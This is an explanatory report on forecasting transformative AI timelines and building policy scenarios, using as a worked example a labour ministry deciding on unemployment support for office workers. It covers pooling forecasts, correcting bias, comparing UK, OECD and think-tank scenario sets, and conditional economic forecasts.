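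In a November 2026 report, METR estimated that research inside Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

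All of the post's authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had given a 27% chance of reaching a similar threshold by 2028.

There are reasons to be cautious about the new dates. Anthropic removed much of the detail from METR's report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this as a way to avoid helping others go faster but accepted that it made METR's work harder to check. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under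 50%. He thinks that many people were only catching up with what the companies had been saying for months, and that a plan that fails if AI takes longer than 2027 is as bad as one that assumes there is more time.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a ministry that wants the actual probability of a given pace of progress has to allow for the chance that someone does. If that pace has a 50% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 40%.

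These revisions partly support Ord. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single update. A plan built around his median would have needed rewriting, but one that allowed for his full range could have stayed in place. The revisions also show that even a broad forecast made in March can be out of date by November, so planners should record the date of every forecast as well as its threshold.

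### Pooling three forecasters

The foundation and the ministry commission three people to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. In this example, the term means AI that passes the foundation's test on remote office projects. Each forecaster gives the chance that such AI will have arrived by the end of each of three years.

| | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
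| Forecaster A | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Forecaster B | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecaster C | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Equal-weight average | 23% | 43% | 68% |

The planner pools the forecasts with equal weights by averaging each column. For 2030, that gives (50 + 15 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 23%. The median is the date at which the pooled chance reaches 50%. The chance rises from 43% in 2035 to 68% in 2045, or about 2.5 percentage points a year, so it passes 50% a little under three years after 2035, near 2038.

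Averaging the forecasters' median dates would be a mistake. C gives only 45% by 2045, so C's median falls after the table ends, and the average would depend heavily on a guess at that date. It would also discard the early probabilities that a planner needs most. For example, B's median and the pooled median are both near 2038, but B gives 15% by 2030, while the pooled probability is 23%.

The pooled forecast gives three scenarios, rounded because the inputs do not justify more precision:

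- fast, with transformative AI by the end of 2030: 25%
- middle, from 2031 to 2045: 45%
- slow, after 2045 or never: 30%

The minister should not compare the 25% with the 20% threshold for building the scheme now, because the 25% is a probability about what AI can do, while the threshold applies to the probability of heavy job losses in 2029 and 2030.

The estimate also depends on how the planner combines the forecasts. The median of the three forecasts for 2030 is only 15%, because it doesn't reflect how far A's forecast is from the others. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which here gives about 17%. Panels usually report medians, which limit the effect of careless or extreme answers. But if A might well be right, the simple average is better for planning, because it gives A's forecast a third of the weight.

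The weights need not be equal. If A gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the pooled chances become 30%, 51% and 74%, and the median moves to about 2035. If C gets half instead, they become 19%, 36% and 63%, and the median moves to about 2040. The pooled chance of the fast scenario therefore ranges from 19% to 30% depending on whether C or A is favoured, which is much narrower than the 5% to 50% range of the three individual forecasts.

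A better record on similar questions is a good reason to give some forecasters more weight than others. The 2022 tournament gives little reason to favour either superforecasters or experts as a group, because the gap between its most and least accurate groups was small and not statistically significant. Individuals may differ more, and the Institute plans to identify which panellists prove most accurate.

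Another good reason to weight forecasters unequally is that they may not be independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead use versions of the same model. A planner who counted their forecasts separately alongside Ord's would give that model three-quarters of the weight, and all three forecasts moved together when METR's report came out. It would be safer to average the three and count the result once, or perhaps a little more than once, since they choose different inputs. Liking a forecaster's conclusion is a bad reason to give it more weight, and the easiest way to avoid doing that is to set the weights before seeing the numbers.

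### What the record shows

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The table combines some of his cases with results from the panel. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming.

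| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | Median expert: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% by the time the results came out |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours long by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
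| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd judges that AI solved one in September 2026, though he had given this only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. The panel's question about the prize problems had a deadline of 2040, so the experts who gave it a 30% chance or less were wrong by a wide margin, although it is not very surprising for a single event with a 30% chance to happen.

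The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters in the institute's earlier work also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had speeded up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also underestimated what steady exponential growth does to a low score. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in one period. A forecaster who adds two points each time expects 12% after four more periods, but a score that keeps doubling reaches 64%. (It must then slow down, as no score can pass 100%.)

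The record is less bad than it looks in the table, because most of the rows depend on the general rate of AI progress in 2025 and 2026. A forecaster who misjudged that rate could miss on all of them through that one mistake. Of Todd's own formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two were far too slow.

Individual tests can also exaggerate progress. One reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the relevant LiveCodeBench Pro set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2 solved five of them, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The jump in the best single score therefore made progress look larger than it was. Still, Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, so the experts' forecast for 2030 was clearly too low.

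### Correcting for a known lean

A planner who knows that forecasters tend to predict slower progress than occurs can adjust their forecasts. The adjustment should be based on past forecasts about similar questions, preferably by the same forecasters. The planner compares how long the forecasters expected things to take with how long those things took, and lengthens or shortens the new forecast accordingly.

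Todd, for example, suggests that when company leaders expect something in six months, it should be expected in six to 18 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in August 2026 that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 13 to 17 months.

In the worked example, suppose events take 80% as long as the three forecasters expect. What they expect within five years would then arrive within four, so the corrected chance for the end of 2030 is their original chance for the end of 2031. That is about 27% if the pooled chance rises evenly between 2030 and 2035. If events took only half as long as expected, the corrected chance for 2030 would be their original chance for 2034, about 39%.

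Choosing between those corrections is a matter of judgement. Todd expected the FrontierMath score to reach 97% in 2030, but it was already at 94% about a year after he made the forecast. Applying that ratio to office work would bring the pooled median forward to about 2029. A partial correction is more defensible, because the full one would treat a mathematics test as a guide to every kind of office project.

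Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Todd says that he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Adjusting those forecasts for the same mistakes would correct for them twice. An adjustment can also come at the wrong time. Anyone who concluded in January 2026 that the *AI 2027* authors always expected too much too soon, and pushed their dates back, would have done so shortly before the authors moved them earlier again.

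A long run of revisions in the same direction is a better sign of bias. Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they should have revised already. In the large surveys of AI researchers, forecast dates moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the panel's estimates of AI's importance rose between 2025 and 2026. This suggests experts as a group still react too slowly to news about what AI can do, which is a reason to test a plan against a higher chance of fast progress than the experts give.

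The ministry and the foundation keep the probability of the fast scenario at 25% because they have no track record for these three forecasters. They also check whether their choices would change if the probability were 40%.

### From benchmarks to dates and jobs

Even if forecasts of benchmark results have a well-measured bias, forecasts of what a planner needs to know may not share it. Benchmark tasks can be marked by a computer and usually come with clear instructions and all the necessary information. Office work involves changing instructions, missing information and colleagues who need persuading. Todd expected a similar gap within mathematics, between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, but it turned out smaller than he expected. The gap could still be larger in an insurance office.

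In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that AI's performance in real work lags far behind its test results. He says the length of tasks that AI reliably completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the usual extrapolations implied. His data include little or nothing from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so the two findings don't directly conflict. But METR's estimate of twice the past rate depends partly on an index of benchmark scores. If Naam is right that such scores increasingly exaggerate what AI does in practice, the November revisions were too large.

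Forecasts of social change must also predict how people will respond to what AI can do. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, and asks why growth and job losses have not followed. In Todd's scoring, likewise, the forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming were right that the economy would go on much as before. Adjusting all their forecasts towards faster change would have made the economic ones less accurate.

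The best-known example is computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that within about five years radiologists would no longer be needed to read scans. The Townhall opinion piece *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why the prediction failed. Reading scans became cheaper and faster, but hospitals responded by doing more of them. He had also based his picture of the profession on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people, while most radiologists do other work too.

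Hinton's forecast of the technology was much closer, as regulators have now approved about 100 AI systems for interpreting scans. The example doesn't support Townhall's conclusion that governments should not legislate on the basis of such guesses. Demand for scans could grow because many patients had been going without them, but demand for routine insurance paperwork may not grow similarly. The minister therefore needs to combine the forecasters' 25% with estimates of how many office workers would lose their jobs if AI could do most of their work, and how many would lose them anyway.

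## Building a small set of contrasting scenarios

The minister has a pooled forecast that puts the chance of AI being able to do most remote office work by the end of 2030 at 25%, but it doesn't describe what the country would be like if that happened. Employers might replace their office staff, or the law might require a person to approve whatever the AI decides. Those futures need different policies, and a set of scenarios can distinguish between them where a forecast of AI's abilities cannot.

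A scenario workshop usually produces three to five stories, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues. Each story should be internally consistent, bear on the decision and challenge what the organisation already expects. The stories should also differ in structure, rather than being mild, medium and severe versions of the same future.

### Four ways to build a set

| Method | How it works | When it suits | Main weakness |
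|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | Cross two uncertainties to get four worlds | A short workshop on a decision that depends mostly on two things | Everything else stays in the background |
| Combine and prune | Combine the outcomes of several uncertainties, then discard combinations that make no sense | A set that many departments will share | It takes months, and the pruning depends on judgement |
| Branches by pace | Describe the world at several speeds of AI progress | A common baseline to which others will add detail | It can leave out how people use AI |
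| One detailed story | Follow a single chain of events, month by month | Making an unfamiliar future concrete | Readers may take it for a prediction |

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the two-axis method with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise. One axis is whether the oil-producing countries act together, and the other is whether their region is at peace. If they act together and war breaks out, they impose an embargo. If they do not act together and the region stays peaceful, oil flows and the economy grows. An analyst might develop only these two scenarios and leave out the other two combinations as less instructive.

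The method works less well when the variables on the two axes tend to move together. If more capable AI nearly always spreads faster, a chart of capability against adoption has two likely corners and two unlikely ones. A planner may still want to include one of the unlikely corners. The minister, for instance, needs to consider a future in which AI is very capable but employers hardly use it.

Whichever method they use, workshop participants can consider only as many factors as they have time for, and they lean towards futures that feel familiar. Few organisations have the resources to repeat the exercise whenever conditions change. Abdelwahed and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates scenarios from a list of actors, possible events and rules. One test began with relations among six countries in January 2021. Those countries form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or at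 peace, giving 32,768 combinations. The program found eight outcomes reachable within five events, including all three wars that had broken out between these countries by January 2026. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in 2021 would have been, because the program's designers already knew about the wars.

### The UK's 2023 scenarios

The best-documented use of combining and pruning is by the Government Office for Science, which advises the UK government on scientific evidence. It built its first set of scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and published them in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (April 2025). Its replacement, *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), explains how the team chose the original five.

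The team first picked five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and who can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations.

Next, the team tested each outcome against every other to find pairs that could not occur together. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to check, and ruling out a pair eliminates every combination that contains it. For example, if the team had decided that very weak AI could not be in use everywhere, that would have eliminated eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still turn out in eight ways. After these checks, 13 combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

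The team, which consulted more than 70 experts over the whole project, then wrote a full story for each of the five. The 32 combinations contained only extremes, but the finished scenarios have scores from 1 to 5, and one of them, *AI "Wild West"*, has a 3 for capability. A combination of outcomes describes only where the world ends up, so the writers also have to find a believable route to it. In the Shell example, an embargo makes sense only while the producers cooperate, so a story in which they fall out and the embargo continues would be inconsistent, although each event is possible.

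The experts voted for scenarios that were varied and useful, so the result does not show which futures are likely. The team also deliberately left out futures with new UK government policies, because officials needed a neutral background for testing such policies. It left out largely benign futures too. The Government Office for Science explained that most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action, which the scenarios excluded.

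### What aged in three years

The 2026 update keeps the original uncertainties with small changes. The most useful change separates job losses from AI adoption, which makes six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. The update groups its five scenarios by how capable AI is in 2030. In *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, progress has slowed and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, progress has continued and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

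The table sets each new scenario beside the old one that the Government Office for Science considers most similar. Where there are two scores, the first is from 2023.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Adoption | Cooperation | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
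| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 |

(The update's own comparison gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but its full description gives a 3.)

The scenarios with the least AI progress became outdated fastest. In *AI Disappoints*, AI had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. The Office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint so conclusively, and even in *Slow Burn*, AI writes nearly all software by 2030. A capability score of 1 now means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so the fall from 3 in *AI "Wild West"* to 1 in *Open Frontier* reflects a slowdown in progress rather than weaker AI.

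The Office also raised its score for the use of AI in *AI Disrupts the Workforce* from 3 in 2023 to 5, because it now believes that mass job losses would require many more firms to adopt the technology. Making displacement a separate uncertainty helps the minister even more. *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* have equally capable AI and fairly similar adoption, but different effects on jobs. In the first, firms mostly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In the second, unemployment reaches the level of a recession, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work.

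The Office also corrected some of its 2023 choices. It merged a scenario about powerful but unpredictable AI into *Take-Off* because the two overlapped, and lowered the safety score from 4 to 1 to match the story. It also added *Augmented Growth*, which has an economic boom and international safety standards, to balance the risks with opportunities.

The list of uncertainties held up much better than the scenarios built from it. This suggests that planners can keep a set of scenarios current with little effort by reviewing the list every few years and checking the scores and stories more often.

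The new set still lacks a scenario in which AI is very capable but not widely used. All three scenarios with a capability score of at least 3 have an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Office acknowledges that laws, costs or public distrust could keep very capable AI out of wide use, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. A ministry that used the five scenarios unchanged would not test its scheme against that future.

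### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that differ only in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates the AI in each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. AI from late 2024 scores 2 or 3 on all nine. The scores stay there if progress stalls, and reach 5 on the seven abilities that don't involve robotics if progress accelerates.

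The scenarios are made concrete by extending a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, and it had been doubling about every seven months.

- If progress stalls, it doubles once more and stops.
- If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so that seven months becomes about nine, then 12, then 15.
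- If progress continues, the doubling time stays at seven months.
- If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% figure is fairly arbitrary, and it greatly affects the timeline. The world of the fastest scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, but in 2034 if each came only 3% faster.

The OECD interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics and then had a larger expert group review the drafts. The interviewees mostly expected AI in 2030 to resemble the "slows" or "continues" scenario, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible. For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues also list reasons to believe it, reasons to doubt it and a historical parallel. The parallel for the stall is passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots.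 Listing reasons is good practice for any set of scenarios, because readers who reject one can say which reason they find unconvincing.

The main scenarios assume that AI's abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Eight variants relax that assumption. In one, AI is very capable but cannot remember what it learns on the job, which could matter greatly to an employer deciding whether to replace an experienced clerk.

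The scenarios omit almost everything that happens after an AI system is built. Employment, public opinion and relations between countries appear only as influences on the speed of progress. This suits the OECD's divided membership, because a government can accept the four speeds without accepting anyone's account of how AI will affect society. A labour ministry using the scenarios has to add that account itself.

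### Five futures from a European think tank

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors that could change an important decision about AI. It kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. One question is whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. This threshold can be compared with later evidence. For example, Lifland and his co-authors put the speedup at Anthropic at 1.7-fold in November 2026.

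Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The team looked at two or three answers at a time and removed combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it judged that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could greatly accelerate research, which removed 128 combinations. It then grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

The team cut some scenarios based on what it wanted policymakers to think about. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI and no large-scale misuse follows, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. This kept the set small, but it also makes the scenarios unsuitable for judging whether openly available models are dangerous on balance.

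*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, several with alternative endings. It charts them by the speed of progress and the concentration of AI development. These axes came after the scenarios and help explain them, whereas a two-axis workshop starts with the axes and uses them to generate scenarios. The five are *The Plateau*, in which progress is slow and shared by many developers; *Big AI*, in which a few companies dominate; *Diplomacy*; *Arms Race*; and *Take-off*.

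Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of the experts thought a long, tense stand-off was just as relevant, so the scenario now has an ending for each. The Centre chose experts without direct ties to industry to keep commercial interests out, whereas the UK's advisers included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. Industry staff may know more about what is coming, but they also have a stake in how governments respond.

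For the minister, the most important omission is job loss. The Centre considered including a rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points as a factor, but dropped it because unemployment depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. That is reasonable for a study of who controls advanced AI, but the minister's decision depends on that factor.

The three sets have much in common, including a future in which progress slows and one in which it takes off. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sets were not developed entirely independently. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, also commented on the Centre's scenarios and was an outside adviser on the UK update. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were in the Centre's expert group.

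### One detailed story

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company month by month as its AI systems take over AI research, and splits near the end into two outcomes. A single story like this shows how one event could lead to the next, while the range of possible futures is easier to see in a set of contrasting scenarios.

A writer who must say what happens each month cannot hide a gap behind a phrase such as "AI transforms the economy". Readers can also check a detailed story as time passes, and its authors could estimate how fast events were moving compared with the story only because it had dates. Such a story can supply material for a broader set of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations says that an earlier story by Kokotajlo, written in 2021 about the years to 2026, suggested factors to track, such as the supply of computing power and competition between organisations.

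The same detail causes the main problem, which is that readers can treat one possible route as the only one. Many took *AI 2027* as a prediction for the year in its title, which stayed the same as the authors revised their dates. Someone who can think of a way to prevent one event in the story may dismiss the danger altogether, though other routes could lead to the same outcome. Readers can dismiss optimistic stories in the same way.

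Like Wack's "three miracles", a detailed story is less probable than it seems. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. People often find a story more convincing when it has more detail, even though adding detail can never make it more likely.

In most AI stories, though, the steps are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research speeds up sharply. If it does, each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to about 31%. Treating the steps as independent gives 11%, which is too low when they share a cause.

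A plan usually doesn't need the whole story to come true. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, eight happen on average, so a story can be mostly right even if some of its steps don't happen. Reducing a story to the steps a decision depends on makes it more probable and more useful. The minister, for example, can ignore the parts about spies and rival laboratories and keep four steps: AI becomes able to do office work, it becomes cheap, employers replace staff with it, and all of this happens by 2030. If those steps also had an 80% chance each and were independent, the chance of all four would be 41%.

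A single detailed scenario is useful for explaining an unfamiliar future to a sceptical cabinet or for finding the weak points in a plan. It is a poor basis for a budget unless the planner also writes at least one scenario with a different outcome.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

None of the three institutions assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The UK report puts likelihood outside its scope and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The OECD considers the future too uncertain for probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding them but left them out because it wanted readers to take each future seriously and study the decisions that lead to it.

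There are good reasons not to give scenarios probabilities. Once a scenario is labelled "10%", busy officials may stop reading it, even if it would do the most damage. The numbers would also be hard to interpret. Probabilities should add up to 100% across outcomes that cannot overlap, but the Government Office for Science says that its scenarios can overlap and that one can turn into another. Its scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI, which the office's 2023 report called implausible, so taken literally, each has a probability close to zero.

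Readers can still supply their own probabilities when a set of scenarios leaves them out. The UK set has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. A reader who gives all five equal weight has assumed a 40% chance of a slowdown and a 20% chance of a take-off, without any evidence for either figure.

Some decisions require probabilities. For example, the minister can't apply the 20% threshold for building the scheme now without a probability to compare with it. A foundation that divides its money equally among four scenarios has also judged their importance, even if its board never discussed it.

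The best compromise is to attach probabilities to broad ranges and use scenarios to illustrate what could happen within them. The ministry and the foundation have already attached probabilities to their fast, middle and slow ranges, which cover every possibility without overlapping. Because the scenarios have no probabilities of their own, officials can test a policy against an improbable one without having to defend its odds.

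A government publishing scenarios for general use may still be right to leave out numerical estimates, because its departments face different decisions and the estimates would soon be out of date. Each department should then add its own estimates before it spends money.

### A set for the ministry and the foundation

The ministry and the foundation start with the three ranges and add the uncertainty that matters most to office workers, which is whether employers use AI to replace staff or to help them. This gives six combinations. To keep the set small, the ministry and the foundation keep both versions of the fast future but only one version of each of the others, assuming some replacement in the middle future and very little in the slow one.

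That last choice leaves out a coherent scenario in which progress is slow but job losses are serious. In the UK's *Open Frontier*, for example, progress slows and firms still lay off many junior staff. The ministry notes the omission and can restore the scenario if its options turn out to depend on it.

| Scenario | AI passes the office-work test | What employers do | Minister's first choice | Foundation's first choice |
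|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast replacement | 2029 | Replace many office staff in 2029 and 2030 | Build the full scheme now | Pay for a policy team |
| Fast, with staff kept on | 2029 | Keep their staff, because the law requires a person to approve AI's decisions | Do the groundwork, in case the law changes | Pay for a policy team |
| Middle | 2036 | Hire fewer juniors before 2030 and replace staff in the mid-2030s | Leave existing support alone for now | Train specialists |
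| Slow | After 2045 or never | Use AI as a tool | Leave existing support alone | Keep money for later |

The two fast scenarios share the 25%. Dividing it between them requires a separate forecast of how employers and lawmakers would respond to capable AI.

The last two columns are first guesses at what each client would do if it knew that the scenario was coming. They help check whether the scenarios are different enough. If two scenarios lead a client to the same choice, it can usually merge them. The minister would do the same thing today whether the middle or the slow future was coming, and the foundation would do the same thing for either of the fast ones. Each could therefore manage with three scenarios, but not the same three. A set that suits one organisation can waste another's time or miss a distinction it needs.

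The set should also include a future the client would rather not discuss. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around comfortable futures that seem probable, and suggest preparations for harder futures often help in easier ones too. That is true of cheap preparations such as the minister's groundwork, but less true of the expensive full scheme.

The unwelcome future need not be a catastrophe. A foundation that exists to limit harm from AI may be comfortable discussing disasters but much less comfortable with a slow future in which the specialists it trained have little to do for 20 years. The minister may least want to hear about the future in which staff keep their jobs and an expensive new scheme is barely used. The UK's 2023 set had the opposite fault. All its futures were difficult, so departments could not see what problems success might bring. *Augmented Growth* describes some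 of these problems, including shortages of computing power and workers who cannot do their jobs when the AI fails.

The last check is whether events have already ruled a scenario out. In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI in mid-2030 can complete software tasks that take a person four hours. METR's estimate for February 2026, which the UK report quotes, was about 12 hours, so AI had passed the OECD's figure by the month the OECD published it. In the OECD's scenario where progress slows, the figure for 2030 is two days, which means 48 hours because the calculation uses 24-hour days. That is two doublings from 12 hours, so AI would reach it in April 2027 if each doubling takes seven months.

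*The Plateau* has a similar problem. Özcan and colleagues wrote that progress would have flattened further by late 2026, with too little data and investment to train ever-larger models. But AI's best score on FrontierMath had reached 94% by September. The UK's *Slow Burn* is only six months old, but parts of it also look doubtful. Its AI still struggles to produce new insights in 2030, whereas Todd judges that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026.

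These results don't rule out a stall in AI progress. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A planner can keep the slow scenario by having progress stop later and at a higher level. In the ministry's version, AI improves through 2027 and then levels off. Office workers in this scenario spend the years to 2030 with systems somewhat better than those of December 2026, and some could lose their jobs as employers learn to use existing systems.

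## Forecasting outcomes within each scenario

In the ministry's *fast replacement* scenario, employers replace "many" office staff in 2029 and 2030. The existing unemployment insurance could probably cover 50,000 people, but the minister would want the full scheme for 500,000. "Many" could mean either number, so the minister can't act on the scenario until somebody estimates the job losses.

A conditional forecast, made on the assumption that the scenario happens, supplies that estimate. The planner then weights each forecast by its scenario's probability and adds the results:

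overall expectation = sum, over all scenarios, of (probability of the scenario × outcome expected in it)

The scenarios must cover every possibility and must not overlap. The same sum also gives the overall chance of an event. Suppose the ministry's forecasters divide the 25% for fast progress into 15% for replacement and 10% for staff being kept on, and then make these forecasts for 2029 and 2030:

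| Scenario | Probability | Expected rise in unemployed office workers | Chance of a rise of at least 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast replacement | 15% | 400,000 | 80% |
| Fast, with staff kept on | 10% | 80,000 | 15% |
| Middle | 45% | 60,000 | 10% |
| Slow | 30% | 40,000 | 5% |
| Overall | 100% | 107,000 | 19.5% |

The expected rise of 107,000 isn't close to the forecast for any of the four scenarios, and a minister who saw only that figure might decide that the existing support was enough. The last column is more useful for the decision. Its total is so close to the minister's 20% threshold that it gives little reason to prefer either building now or waiting. If fast progress had a 40% chance instead of 25%, and the other probabilities shrank in proportion, the total would be about 26%.

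### The economic-effects study

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists, provides a detailed set of conditional forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to correct for this made little difference.

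The three scenarios are much the same as in the Institute's 2025 panel survey, and describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as a human professional:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and could replace nearly all of a company's customer-service staff. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
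- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every customer-service agent, paralegal and bookkeeper as well as every freelance programmer, and robots can work in any home or factory.

The scenarios cover only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly employers would adopt it. They estimated how likely each scenario was to be an expert panel's most common choice at the end of 2030, a wording that avoids the earlier confusion between probabilities and shares of votes. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The average for rapid progress was 16% among AI specialists, 13% among superforecasters and 18% among the public. All respondents could see an earlier panel's averages as they answered, which may have pulled their answers closer together.

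The table gives the economists' median forecasts for the United States. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and the wealth figure is the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households.

| Outcome | Latest figure in the survey | Forecast period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
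| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Participation | 62.6% | Start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Participation | 62.6% | Start of 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth share | 71.2% | 2030 | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Wealth share | 71.2% | 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

The formula roughly reproduces the overall forecasts. For growth in 2025–2029, it gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, though medians need not combine this way. Economists can expect considerable progress in AI and still forecast ordinary growth because they think moderate progress would barely raise growth, and they give rapid progress too little weight to change the total much.

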